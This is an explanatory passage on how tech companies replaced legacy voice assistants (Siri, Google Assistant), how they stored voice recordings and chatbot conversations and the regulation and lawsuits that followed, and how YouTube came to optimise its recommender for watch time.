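Apple's executives have described the next step differently. Federighi said in June 2025 that version two built on the earlier work rather than starting fresh. A year later Mike Rockwell, who had taken over Siri in 2025, told reporters that Apple had built a working version that was "incremental on top of the original Siri". That version added tool calling, which lets a language model trigger actions in other software. His team was not satisfied and chose a design that needed much larger changes. 9to5Mac's *Apple explains why Siri’s major iOS 27 overhaul took so long* quotes him as saying that Apple "tore it to the ground, rebuilt it from the ground up".

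The plan may have grown between the two statements. According to Bloomberg, Federighi told staff in August 2025 that the revamp would allow a much bigger upgrade than the one Apple had announced. Rockwell may also have been exaggerating. Nobody outside Apple can check how much old code survived, but both men agree that Apple had an incremental version running and decided not to release it.

TechRadar's *‘We tore it to the ground’* (2026) suggests that a company with Apple's experience should have known from the start what an AI assistant needed. By Federighi's account, Apple did know which design it wanted. But that design, version two, was nowhere near ready in 2024, so not using it then was not what Liebowitz and Margolis call a third-degree error, in which a company passes up a better option within reach. Apple's avoidable mistake was to advertise version one before its engineers had shown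 that the two halves worked together. Federighi said Apple would not name a date again until the new version worked at the right quality.

The old code accounts for only part of the delay. Apple also lacked a strong enough language model of its own, and even a start-up with no old assistant to maintain would have had to build or obtain one. In June 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering using models from Anthropic or OpenAI for Siri. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced in a joint statement that Apple's next foundation models would build on Google's Gemini models and help to power a more personal Siri.

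### Siri AI in iOS 27

Apple called the rebuilt assistant Siri AI and released it with iOS 27, the iPhone's new operating system, on 14 September 2026. According to Apple's June announcement, *WWDC26* (2026), it can search a user's messages, emails and photos, act in more apps, answer questions about whatever is on the screen and look things up on the web. It also has its own app, where users can return to earlier conversations. The app went beyond the original promise, since Federighi had said in 2025 that a chatbot "was never the goal".

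Apple initially released Siri AI to only some of its users. It started as a beta in English, and Apple added more languages on 26 October. In the European Union it was at first available on Macs but not on iPhones or iPads, and Apple held it back in China while it dealt with regulatory requirements. On the iPhone it needs a 15 Pro or any model from the 16 onwards. iOS 27 itself runs on much older phones, since Apple tested it on an iPhone 11 Pro Max, so Apple presumably has to keep some form of the old Siri working for people who own those phones.

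Early reviews were mostly good. Christoffel (2026) wrote *iOS 27’s new Siri delivers in every single way I’d hoped for* after a month with the test version. Viticci (2026), in *Siri AI and Apple’s Trickle-Up Strategy*, called it a much better Siri and a probable "massive success". Smith (2026), in *iOS 27 preview*, found it "practical but plain". These reviewers are technology writers who follow Apple closely and like trying new features, so their opinions are weaker evidence of how someone who has used Siri only for kitchen timers since 2015 will react.

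### Google builds a second assistant

Google also planned at first to add to its existing assistant. In 2023 it spoke of "Assistant with Bard", Bard being its chatbot at the time. 9to5Google noted that the phrase implied generative AI would be a new capability within Assistant. Google then renamed the chatbot Gemini and, in February 2024, released it as an Android app that could take Assistant's place. 9to5Google compared the first plan to putting a new engine in a car and the second to building a whole new vehicle, and said the second led to missing features and frustrated users.

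Google published a list of the gaps when the app came out, which 9to5Google (2024) reproduced. Gemini could not do the following:

- play podcasts, news, radio stations or music from other companies' services
- start routines, including those that users had attached to their morning alarms
- set reminders and tasks
- translate a live conversation, which Assistant did in "interpreter mode"

Google advised people who wanted reminders or interpreter mode to switch back to Assistant. This worked while both products existed, and it let Google release Gemini without first rebuilding everything that people used. But Google was already steering users towards Gemini. Within two weeks, anyone who downloaded the Assistant app got Gemini by default and had to switch back manually, according to Android Authority's *The Google Assistant Android app is now Gemini by default* (2024).

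Meanwhile, Google was removing features from Assistant. A Google help page lists features it removed in 2024, including music alarms, the recipe book, the stopwatch on speakers and displays, and rescheduling a calendar event by voice. The company said it was dropping underused features to focus on quality. It later removed interpreter mode, one of the features for which it had sent Gemini users back to Assistant. Whether or not Google intended it, each removal gave people less reason to keep using Assistant.

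Google announced in March 2025 that millions of people had switched to Gemini and that Assistant would disappear from most mobile devices later that year (Marquardt, 2025, *The Assistant experience on mobile is upgrading to Gemini*). Gemini had by then gained some of the most requested functions, such as playing music, setting timers and acting from the lock screen. Google's comparison page, *Introducing Gemini, your new personal AI assistant*, reported that people were more successful with Gemini in side-by-side tests, but gave no figures. It also acknowledged that Gemini might take longer to handle simple requests and might get answers wrong.

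Google missed its deadline for replacing Google Assistant with Gemini. On 20 December 2025, a manager on the Gemini team announced that the move would continue into 2026 so that Google could "deliver a seamless transition" (PPC Land, 2025).

### Removal from phones

In August 2026 Google emailed users that it would start removing Assistant on 4 September and that the process might take a few weeks. After that, nobody would be able to switch back. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Assistant Shutting Down On Mobile Devices On September 4* (2026) reproduces the email, which also covers devices that pair with a phone. Some equipment kept the old assistant:

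| Device | What happens to Assistant | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Phones and tablets that can run Gemini | Google removes it | Gemini takes its place |
| Wear OS watches, headphones, cars using Android Auto | Google removes it | They use the assistant on the paired phone |
| Cars with Google built in | It stays | The software runs in the car, so the phone's assistant does not decide |
| Speakers, smart displays and televisions | It stays for now | Google has separate plans to bring Gemini to them |
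| Phones that cannot run Gemini | It may stay for now | Gemini needs 2 GB of memory and Android 9, and Google excluded Android Go, a version for cheap phones |
| Phones in regions without Gemini | It may stay for now | Google has no replacement to offer there |

The last two exemptions come from *Google finally reveals exactly when your Android phone will lose Google Assistant* (Sharma, 2026), and the memory and software limits come from Google's comparison page. In both cases, removing Assistant would have left people with no Google assistant.

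By the end of September, the option to switch back had disappeared from many phones. In *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, Simons (2026) reported that he could not find it on any of the three phones he tried. Users mostly repeated earlier complaints. On Reddit, people wrote that Assistant had been more reliable for smart-home controls and routines. Simons added that Assistant could carry out some commands without an internet connection, which Gemini could not, and that many people objected to Gemini because it still got simple facts wrong. In August, TechRadar's *'This will be my last Pixel'* had named poor performance on simple tasks as the main complaint. Some people threatened to stop buying Google's Pixel phones, or Android phones altogether.

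Such complaints come from people who care enough to post, and nobody has shown how many of them left. But the complaints match a known weakness of LLMs, whose output can vary. Assistant, like the old Alexa, always responded to a recognised command in the same way. The Decoder's *Google will shut down Google Assistant starting September 2026* therefore called the change a real test of whether a general AI system could be as dependable with everyday commands.

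Some users looked for a way around the removal. In October, *Not ready to give up Google Assistant?* (Bhatia, 2026) reported a workaround that apparently restored Assistant on Android phones. Pixel owners were still complaining about Gemini in mid-November, according to *Google Pixel owners say 'Geminification' has 'ruined' their phones* (Wood, 2026). By removing Assistant, Google was stricter than Amazon, which still lets households return to the old Alexa.

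### The two routes compared

The two replacements took a similar amount of time. Apple took 27 months from its promise in June 2024 to the release of iOS 27, and Google took nearly 31 months from the first Gemini app to the start of the removal. Both missed their own deadlines, Apple by about 17 months if Bloomberg's April 2025 target is right, and Google by eight. But Android users who wanted an LLM assistant had one from February 2024 and could watch it improve, while iPhone owners had the old Siri with modest additions until September 2026.

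Google's users lost more functions. Those who switched early gave up routines and reminders, but they chose to switch and could switch back. Those who stayed with Assistant to the end had no choice, and they lost offline commands and, by their own account, some reliability. Apple did not release its unfinished version to the public, so its customers never had to rebuild their habits around a product that Apple then replaced.

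Apple bore more of the burden itself. It discarded months of work on version one and faced the embarrassment of a public delay, although people who had bought an iPhone in 2024 for the promised features also waited two years for them. Google paid to run two assistants but left much of the work of finding faults to its users, and so learned which missing functions mattered to them. Apple had less chance to learn that before launch because it tested mostly in private.

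Path dependence explains Apple's failed hybrid better than it explains Gemini's long list of missing functions. Apple had trouble merging the two halves because of Siri's history: it had to connect old alarm code to a new system, and a newcomer would have had no such code. But a newcomer would also have had to build timers, reminders and music controls, because people want them from any assistant. Google started again and left some of these functions out at first, though it had added music and timers by March 2025. Routines are a mixed case, because a new company might well offer them, but only an old one has millions of customers who have already set them up and expect them to keep working.

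## Voice recordings and chat histories: data kept by default

In the 2010s, Amazon, Apple and Google also chose to store recordings of users' requests to their voice assistants and to have people listen to a sample of them. Few users knew about the listeners until journalists described them in 2019. Companies that launched chatbots from 2022 onwards made a similar decision about written conversations, which are usually longer and more revealing than a request to set a timer.

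### Why companies kept recordings

Speech recognition software learns from recordings paired with correct transcripts, which people have to write. During training, an algorithm compares the software's own transcript of a recording with the correct one and adjusts the software to reduce the error. Recordings of real requests were the best material available, better than actors reading sentences in a studio, because Echo owners talk across noisy kitchens, in regional accents, about bands and streets with unusual names.

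Thousands of Amazon employees and contractors labelled voice recordings in places including Boston, Costa Rica, India and Romania, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Arkansas Online (2019). A reviewer went through as many as 1,000 clips in a nine-hour shift. One in Boston searched for "Taylor Swift" and marked that the speaker meant the musician. Google's reviewers corrected computer-drafted transcripts, noted whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child, and wrote down every cough, according to *Google employees are eavesdropping, even in your living room*, an investigation by the Belgian public broadcaster VRT NWS.

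Recordings also let a company measure its mistakes. Apple called this grading, and its *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019) explains that reviewers checked whether the user had meant to wake Siri, whether Siri had heard the request correctly and whether the response was appropriate. Apple graded less than 0.2 percent of requests, and Google put its own share at about 0.2 percent, or roughly two million recordings for every billion requests.

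Neither purpose required a company to keep everybody's recordings for years. But engineers could not tell in advance which ones would be useful, and they could train next year's software on this year's audio only if the company had saved it. Keeping everything was the easy choice, and users who never opened their privacy settings accepted it by default.

### Accidental recordings

A smart speaker has to monitor sound before anyone addresses it. It captures short snatches of audio and compares them with its wake word, and engineers decide how close the match must be. With a strict standard, the speaker often fails to respond to its owner, but a loose one lets it start recording when nobody has called it. The French words "avec sa" can set off Alexa, and the Spanish "hecho" sounds like "Echo", another of its wake words.

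Even a small error rate produces many recordings. Suppose a smart speaker picks up 5,000 phrases a day and wrongly detects its wake word in one of every 10,000. It will make an accidental recording every two days on average, and ten million such speakers will make five million a day. These recordings are especially likely to be private, because the people in them were not talking to a machine. Some of those people may be guests who never agreed to the company's terms.

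Accidental recordings gave engineers useful examples of sounds the detector should ignore. Amazon required its reviewers to transcribe them, and one told Bloomberg that each reviewer handled as many as 100 a day. VRT NWS listened to more than 1,000 Google recordings and found 153 in which nobody had said the wake phrase, including bedroom conversations, quarrels and business calls. That share, about 15 percent, is probably higher than the rate among all Google recordings, because Google sent reviewers clips that were difficult for its software.

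### What changed in 2019

Bloomberg published its report on Amazon in April 2019, and VRT NWS published its investigation of Google in July. Later that month, The Guardian reported that Apple's contractors regularly heard medical details, drug deals and couples having sex. All three companies had told users something about how they used recordings, but none had said plainly that people might listen. Amazon, for example, wrote in its FAQ that it used requests "to train our speech recognition and natural language understanding systems".

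Apple suspended grading and apologised on 28 August. It said it would stop keeping audio by default, ask users for permission to keep samples, and let only its own employees listen to them. It would also try to delete any recording that Siri had made by accident. Apple continued to use computer-generated transcripts of everyone's requests.

Google also paused its review and apologised in September. Its post *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant* said that Google did not store audio unless users opted in, and that nobody would review existing users' recordings until those users had confirmed that choice. Google also promised to delete most of the stored audio after a few months. It said Assistant already deleted accidental recordings as soon as it detected the mistake, but the clips that VRT NWS heard show that many mistakes went undetected. Like Apple, Google kept using text,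 and according to a Google privacy page from 2025, human reviewers still read and annotated the text of Assistant requests.

Amazon changed less. In August 2019 it added a setting that let users exclude their recordings from human review, and it later offered automatic deletion after three or 18 months and an option to save nothing. But it still saved recordings from households that left the default settings in place.

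Apple and Google changed course within months because few people outside the companies depended on stored audio. Alarms and skills worked without it, and users didn't have to change their habits. Engineers had less audio to work with, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can collect a large sample even if only a few percent volunteer.

Better technology later reduced the need for customers' recordings. OpenAI trained its speech recogniser Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio and transcripts collected from the internet. By January 2025, iPhones with a recent enough chip could process the audio of Siri requests entirely on the phone, according to Apple's *Our longstanding privacy commitment with Siri* (2025). A company starting now would have less reason to store every customer's voice. But Apple and Google made the reversals of 2019 after the press reports, while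 their engineers still wanted the data, so better technology was not the cause.

### The American order against Amazon

In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and the Department of Justice accused Amazon of keeping data that customers had told it to delete. The complaint alleged that Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings indefinitely unless a parent objected, and that when a parent asked for deletion, Amazon removed files from some databases but kept transcripts in others. More than 800,000 children had their own Alexa profiles. Their recordings were valuable for training because children speak differently from adults.

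According to the FTC, Amazon discovered in early 2018 that it was also failing to delete some location data from the Alexa app, but it took no corrective action until September 2019 and did not have the problem fully under control until early 2022. The agency also alleged that 30,000 employees had access to voice recordings for at least a year, although many of them had no business need for it.

Amazon agreed to a $25 million penalty and a court order. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty* sets out the main duties. Amazon must delete children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months, unless a parent wants to keep them. It must also delete voice and location data on request and tell customers how long it keeps such data. According to the FTC, Amazon also may not create or improve any product with data that customers have asked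 it to delete.

Amazon denied breaking the law, and because it settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true. It said it kept children's recordings to let parents see how their children used Alexa and to provide and improve its services. It also said that it had consulted the FTC before launching Alexa's children's service and that parents could delete recordings themselves. Some parents may well want a record of how their children use Alexa, but that does not explain why Amazon would keep transcripts after a parent asked it to delete them.

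The penalty came to about five cents for each Alexa device Amazon had sold by 2024. The requirement to make deletion work was probably the larger burden.

### Future collection, stored copies and trained models

A company that regrets collecting data may try to stop collecting it, delete the copies it has stored, and remove what a model has learned from them.

Future collection is the easiest to stop, because engineers can change a setting and the company receives less data from that day on. Apple did this with Siri audio in 2019.

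Stored copies are harder to remove because data spreads inside a company. A single request to Alexa produces an audio file and a transcript. Copies of each may go into backups, error reports and training sets, which different teams manage. If the company did not record where the copies went, a customer who presses "delete" may remove only the copy they can see. Amazon allegedly took four years to fix the deletion of location data, which suggests how much work deletion can take when engineers did not plan for it.

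Deleting a child's recording does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Training on one recording slightly changes a very large number of numerical values inside the model, and every other recording changes the same values, so the model has no separate entry for that child that an engineer could erase.

The surest remedy is to retrain the model without the deleted data, which can cost many millions of dollars for a large model. Engineers can reduce that cost by planning ahead, for example by dividing the training data into ten parts, training a small model on each and combining the models' answers. To remove one recording, they then retrain only the model that used it, which takes about a tenth of the effort. But ten small models may perform worse than one large one. Engineers can also train an existing model further so that it stops reproducing certain material, though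 it is difficult to prove that no trace remains.

American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete models. The FTC announced a settlement with Ring, Amazon's home camera company, on the same day as the Alexa case. Ring had to delete models and algorithms derived from videos it had unlawfully reviewed. The FTC's list of the Alexa terms includes no such requirement, only the ban on using deleted data for new work. Amazon could therefore keep any improvement its speech recognition had already gained from the disputed recordings.

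The risk of training on stored personal data depends on the model. A speech recogniser trained on a child's recording may understand children slightly better, and nobody is likely to extract the child's words from it. An LLM can sometimes repeat rare passages from its training text word for word, so a private letter in its training data poses a greater risk.

### The lawsuits over Siri and Google Assistant

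Users also sued Apple over accidental recordings, alleging that Siri recorded them without the wake phrase and that Apple passed the conversations to contractors or advertisers. Apple says it has never made Siri data available for advertising. In January 2025 it agreed to pay $95 million without admitting wrongdoing, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves $95 million Apple settlement over Siri privacy case* (2025). Owners could claim up to $20 per device for up to five devices. Apple also agreed to confirm that it had deleted individual Siri recordings from before October 2019.

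Google agreed to pay $68 million in a similar case. Users complained of seeing advertisements after "false accepts", when Google Assistant mistook ordinary speech for its wake phrase (Insurance Journal, 2026). Google denies wrongdoing. The judge gave final approval on 13 October 2026, more than seven years after the first complaint. By then, about 1.49 million people had filed claims (Rijo, 2026).

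People who bought a Google device will receive roughly $18 to $56 each, while people whose conversations Assistant recorded by mistake will receive about $2 to $10. The difference reflects the strength of their legal claims. Before the settlement, the court had let buyers sue as a group for breach of contract and unfair competition, but had refused to let the people in the recordings sue as a group over privacy. People recorded by accident may not know it happened, so their claims are harder to establish than those of buyers, who can point to a price and a broken promise.

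### Amazon withdraws local processing

Amazon had meanwhile let some customers keep their voices off its servers with a setting called "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which turned speech into text on the device. Only American customers who used English could turn it on, and only on one version of the Echo Dot speaker and two Echo Show displays. Amazon ended the setting on 28 March 2025, the month after it announced Alexa+. BGR's *You Can No Longer Stop Alexa From Sending Voice Recordings To Amazon* quotes Amazon's email to customers, which said that Alexa's new generative AI features "rely on the processing power of Amazon's secure cloud".

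Amazon said fewer than 0.03 percent of its customers used the setting, according to the Associated Press report in Newsday. It switched them to "Don't save recordings", under which Amazon receives the audio but does not keep it. Jackson (2025) reported in *Do You Hear What I Hear?* that the change also disabled voice ID, which lets Alexa recognise who is speaking. These customers' privacy now depended on Amazon deleting what it received, which the government had accused it of failing to do two years earlier.

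The generative AI explanation is only partly convincing. An LLM too large for a speaker has to run on a server, but the speaker could still turn speech into text and send only the text. Apple handles audio on the phone and sends more demanding requests to its own servers. However, newer models can work directly with sound, including tone of voice, and Amazon would have had to maintain separate software for very few people. A new company would probably not build that option for so small a group either, so the present cost of maintaining it explains the withdrawal better than any earlier decision does.

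Goldman's sources said that Amazon's stored commands had also been little help in teaching an LLM to converse. Chatbot companies were collecting the conversational data that Amazon's recordings lacked.

### Training on chats

Chatbots needed human labelling for much the same reason as speech recognisers. An LLM that has only learned to predict text may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. To train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used prompts that customers had typed into a test page. People wrote good answers to some and ranked the model's answers to others. Real prompts mattered because OpenAI's staff could not guess everything people would ask.

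When OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free research preview in November 2022, it told users that its trainers might review their conversations to improve the system. From 1 March 2023, OpenAI stopped training on data that companies sent through its API unless they agreed to it. Many companies would not have sent confidential documents otherwise, and they could take their business elsewhere. People using the free website had less bargaining power, and OpenAI continued to train on their conversations by default.

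In April 2023, a few weeks after Italy's privacy regulator temporarily blocked ChatGPT, OpenAI gave personal accounts a single switch that controlled both training and saved history. A user who refused training also lost the list of past conversations. This loss was unnecessary, since a company can show people their old chats without training on them. OpenAI later separated the two settings.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, at first did not normally train on personal users' chats unless they gave permission, for example by submitting feedback. It could also use conversations that its safety systems had flagged. On 28 August 2025 it announced new terms for free and paid personal accounts, which required users to choose whether to allow training. The switch in the notice was already set to "on". For users who left it on, Anthropic extended how long it kept their chats from 30 days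 to five years. It said the data would help improve Claude's safety and its abilities in areas such as coding and reasoning.

The change covered only new chats and old ones that a user reopened. Other conversations held under the earlier promise stayed out of training. Business customers kept their existing terms.

By the end of 2025 the defaults for personal accounts at three large services were similar:

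| Service | Training on chats | How long the company keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | On unless the user turns it off | Until the user deletes them, then usually up to 30 days |
| Gemini | On unless the user turns off saved activity | 18 months, or up to three years for chats that human reviewers have seen |
| Claude | The user must choose, with the switch preset to "on" | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until deletion, then up to 30 days |

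Anthropic's history is evidence against explaining these defaults by path dependence. If ChatGPT's early terms survived only through inertia, a company that began with stricter terms would have had little reason to move towards them. Anthropic made that move when it already had a strong product and many users who might object. The likelier explanation is that real conversations are valuable to any company training a chatbot. The exemption for business accounts supports this, because the same companies set a different default for customers who can insist on one.

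### New uses for old conversations

A stored conversation can become more valuable after the user has forgotten it. In 2023, a user might ask a chatbot for gluten-free recipes, then for help with a letter to a landlord in Leeds, and later for exercises for a sore knee. At that point these are three separate chats in a list the user can scroll through. A stronger model can read all three and infer that the user rents a home in Leeds, may have coeliac disease and has trouble with a knee. It can produce this summary, which the user never wrote, without anyone collecting new data.

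Memory features search a user's old chats for relevant passages or keep a short summary of them, then add the result to the prompt when the user asks something new. Someone who once mentioned avoiding gluten can therefore ask for dinner ideas and get gluten-free dishes without repeating the restriction. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025 so that it could draw on all of a user's past conversations. Many people find this convenient, which gives them a reason to keep their history and stay with the same company.

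Companies can use the same inferences to target advertising. In December 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began in most countries to use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements they see. A company can do this with a short chat history, but a longer one may let it build a more detailed profile.

Developers have also found more uses for old logs in training. A long session in which a user corrects a chatbot's program five times shows what went wrong and what finally worked, so developers of agents can learn more from it than from a single question and answer. Users who accepted data collection from a weak chatbot could not have foreseen all these uses, and often neither could the company. This is a small-scale example of the Collingridge dilemma, though companies can soften it by asking users again before reusing old data for a new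 purpose. Anthropic's exclusion of finished chats had a similar effect.

### A court makes OpenAI keep deleted chats

Stored conversations can also become evidence. The New York Times and other publishers sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that ChatGPT's output logs might show it reproducing their articles. They worried that users who had obtained articles this way would delete their chats. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

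OpenAI normally erased deleted chats within 30 days. The court order required it to keep them in a separate store, including those of people who had used ChatGPT's temporary mode to avoid leaving a record. The order covered free and most paid accounts and ordinary API customers, but not the Enterprise and Edu versions or API customers whose contracts barred OpenAI from storing their data. OpenAI objected that this forced it to break its privacy promises to users who had no part in the lawsuit, but a higher judge upheld the order in June.

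OpenAI's obligation to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to keep the data it had already set aside. In November the court ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a higher judge upheld that order in January 2026.

Promising to delete data protects users less than never storing it. OpenAI could intend to delete chats as promised and still be unable to do so once a court ordered it to keep them. Most users saw no change on the screen, because deleted chats still disappeared from their lists.

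### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character.AI, founded in 2021, lets people talk to invented characters. It had a stronger reason than most chatbot companies to store conversations, because its product would be much worse if characters forgot earlier ones. Users talk with a character for weeks or months, and the company keeps every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

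Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and asked the court to let it sell substantially all of its assets, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The Justice Department's bankruptcy official, 39 states and Washington, D.C., asked for an independent privacy ombudsman to advise on the user data. Character.AI argued that its privacy policy already allowed the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026).

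In late November, 42 attorneys general challenged the sale. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) sets out their case. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. It included sexual conversations and talks with "therapist" characters about self-harm and eating disorders. Each chat was linked to the user's profile and internet address, and to risk scores if the company had flagged the user. The states said the proposed terms would not limit how the buyer used the data or require it to honour deletion requests. They also quoted the company's privacy policy: "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration".

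The disclosed bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company formed in Delaware on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it as the lead bidder. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, backs the company.

Smirks and Pangs won the auction for Character.AI's platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney won certain legal claims and a licence to some of the company's intellectual property for $20 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), Character.AI denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer. It said the new owner would run the service and users would keep their characters and chat histories, but the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The court had scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December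 to decide whether to approve the sale.

Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main demands, though it will miss children who registered as adults. The announcement says the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but gives no specific limits on what it may do with adults' chats. Deleting all the histories would solve that problem, but many users would lose conversations they value. The states instead wanted sensitive data left out and enforceable conditions on the rest.

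A newcomer offering the same kind of service would also need to remember conversations, so path dependence does not explain why Character.AI stored them. But a newcomer would not need to keep an internet address and a risk score attached to every chat indefinitely. It could also let users keep the only readable copy on their own devices, which would leave a bankruptcy court far less to sell but make the service less convenient and harder to monitor for abuse.

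## YouTube: watch time as the goal of recommendations

YouTube also records what its users do, and software called a recommender system uses those records to choose which videos to show each person next. It estimates how a user would respond to each video, for example whether they would click on it or watch to the end, and puts the videos with the best estimates at the top. YouTube's staff decide which response counts as success. They used views until 2012, when they switched to watch time, the minutes people spend watching.

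In 2008 YouTube ranked videos by overall popularity, so someone who mostly watched cooking might get sport and music. Later it compared users with each other. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube engineering executive, explains in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that if people who like the same tennis videos as you also watch jazz, YouTube may show you jazz. Several programs first pick a few hundred candidates from an enormous catalogue, and a ranking model then scores each one.

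### From views to minutes

Goodrow took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, when his team put views above everything else. The engineers used machine learning to make the recommender maximise clicks, and views rose sharply. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), the team then noticed that a user looking for footage of a recent fight would click on a picture of a punch and find a man in his living room talking about the fight. The user would go on to try other videos, and the software counted every click as a success, even when the video was a disappointment.

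On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its suggestions. Daily views immediately fell by about 20 percent, though Goodrow says as many people visited as before. YouTube made the same change to its search results that October. The average view grew from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95 minutes later in the year, according to Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*. Softpedia also reported that total viewing time had fallen along with views, while YouTube said it had risen immediately.

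YouTube gave its reasons in *Why We Focus on Watch Time*. Longer viewing suggested that people were happier with what they had found, and it gave creators more opportunities to earn revenue. YouTube therefore credited a video with the time people spent watching it and with the viewing that followed.

The switch to watch time mostly hurt creators who had relied on misleading titles. One told Goodrow, "I'm gonna have to go back to work!" Others tried shortening their videos so that viewers would finish a larger share of them, or lengthening them to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither approach was sure to work.

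### A billion hours a day

In autumn 2012 YouTube's chief executive, Salar Kamangar, and his deputies set a target of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. That was ten times YouTube's daily viewing at the time and about a fifth of the hours people spent watching television, according to The Information. Managers told employees that the target mattered more than other measures, including revenue, and would guide every major decision. YouTube reached the target in 2016, as Goodrow announced in *You know what's cool?*.

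*YouTube Now Tracks 'Quality Watch Time'* (Bergen and Shaw, 2019) reported that YouTube used such company-wide measures to decide how to pay staff and build software, including the recommender.

At a Los Angeles trial in February 2026 over whether such services are addictive, a lawyer questioned Goodrow about the target. The lawyer pointed out that Goodrow's pay had risen with the company's share price, so he gained from more viewing. Goodrow replied, "YouTube is not designed to maximise time," according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction* (2026). Pay linked to a share price is a looser incentive than a bonus for minutes watched. His answer fits YouTube's later measures better than it fits the instructions employees received in 2012.

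### How a neural network learned to predict minutes

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a much stronger recommender and shows how its mathematics includes the goal of watch time. The ranking network learns from impressions, the occasions when YouTube showed somebody a video. Suppose YouTube showed a video 1,000 times and 20 people clicked. Logistic regression, a standard method, would estimate the odds of a click as 20 clicks to 980 non-clicks, or about 0.02.

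YouTube's engineers changed the weight of each example. An impression without a click still counts as 1, but an impression with a click counts as the number of minutes the person watched. For N impressions and k clicks, with watch times T₁ to T_k, the network learns these odds:

odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_k) / (N − k)

If each of the 20 people who clicked watched for 5 minutes, the odds are 100/980, or about 0.102. This is close to the true average of 0.1 minutes per impression (100 minutes over 1,000 impressions) because clicks are rare. The odds equal the true average divided by 1 − p, where p is the share of impressions that get a click. At a click rate of 2 percent, the estimate is about 2 percent too high, but at 50 percent it would be twice the true figure. The network's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so exponentiating it gives the estimated minutes per impression.

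The effect on ranking is easiest to see with three invented videos, each shown 1,000 times:

| Video | Clicks | Minutes per click | Total minutes | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.056 |
| Match highlights | 20 | 5 | 100 | 0.102 |
| Gossip that viewers later regret | 20 | 8 | 160 | 0.163 |

Ranking videos by watch time instead of clicks moves those with misleading titles from the top to the bottom, which is the improvement YouTube wanted in 2012. But it can put a gossip video first even if viewers regret watching it, because the formula doesn't measure regret.

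### Why a stronger recommender made the goal matter more

Suppose 1,000 videos match a user's interests. For 990 of them, the minutes she watches are a fair guide to how much she values the video. The other ten hold her attention longest and leave her annoyed with herself. A weak recommender that recognises only the topic picks roughly at random, so it shows her one of the ten about 1 percent of the time. With the same goal and the same videos, a recommender that predicts her minutes perfectly puts all ten at the top of the list.

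Better prediction also helps her find the best of the other 990, so she may still be better off overall. But a flaw in the goal does more harm as the software gets better at optimizing for that goal. YouTube had already seen this in 2011, when views went from a tolerable measure to a bad one because of machine learning.

The recommender's share of watch time grew from 40 percent in early 2014 to 70 percent by late 2017, according to a Reuters report carried by Arab News (2017). In 2019 Google researchers described a program that picked candidate videos using reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the rewards its own choices bring. They judged it by how much time users spent watching, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The program only nominated videos, and a separate model still ranked them.

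Better AI made a new design more attractive for Alexa, but at YouTube it also made keeping an old goal more harmful.

### Asking viewers what they thought

Jim McFadden, a YouTube engineer, watched a commencement speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and thought it was very good, but noticed that nothing in YouTube's data recorded how much he had liked it. He also worried that many people felt they had wasted their evenings watching sports clips and make-up tutorials.

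YouTube began surveying viewers. In one version, viewers rated a video they had recently watched on a five-point scale from "one of the worst" to "one of the best". By late 2017 the surveys reached nearly 10 percent of users. A spokeswoman later said the recommender shifted to satisfaction in 2016, whereas Reuters reported that the survey-based feature arrived in January 2017. These may be stages of the same work. Reuters still described maximising viewing time as YouTube's main goal.

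Goodrow's 2021 post explains a measure called "valued watchtime". Viewers rate a video from one to five stars, and the time they spent watching it counts only if they give it four or five. Since most viewers never respond, YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings, and it checks the predictions against real ratings that were not used in training.

In the invented example, suppose viewers give four or five stars to 90 percent of the minutes they spend on the highlights and 40 percent of the minutes they spend on the gossip. The highlights then have 90 valued minutes and the gossip has 64, so the highlights move ahead of the gossip.

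Surveys can show that viewers regret watching a video, but not that the video is false. Goodrow acknowledged in 2017 that if someone enjoyed a video calling the moon landing a hoax, YouTube would recommend it more widely. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher quoted by Bergen and Shaw, made a similar point about extremist channels, whose audiences tend to like what they see. Satisfaction is therefore also a flawed goal for a strong recommender.

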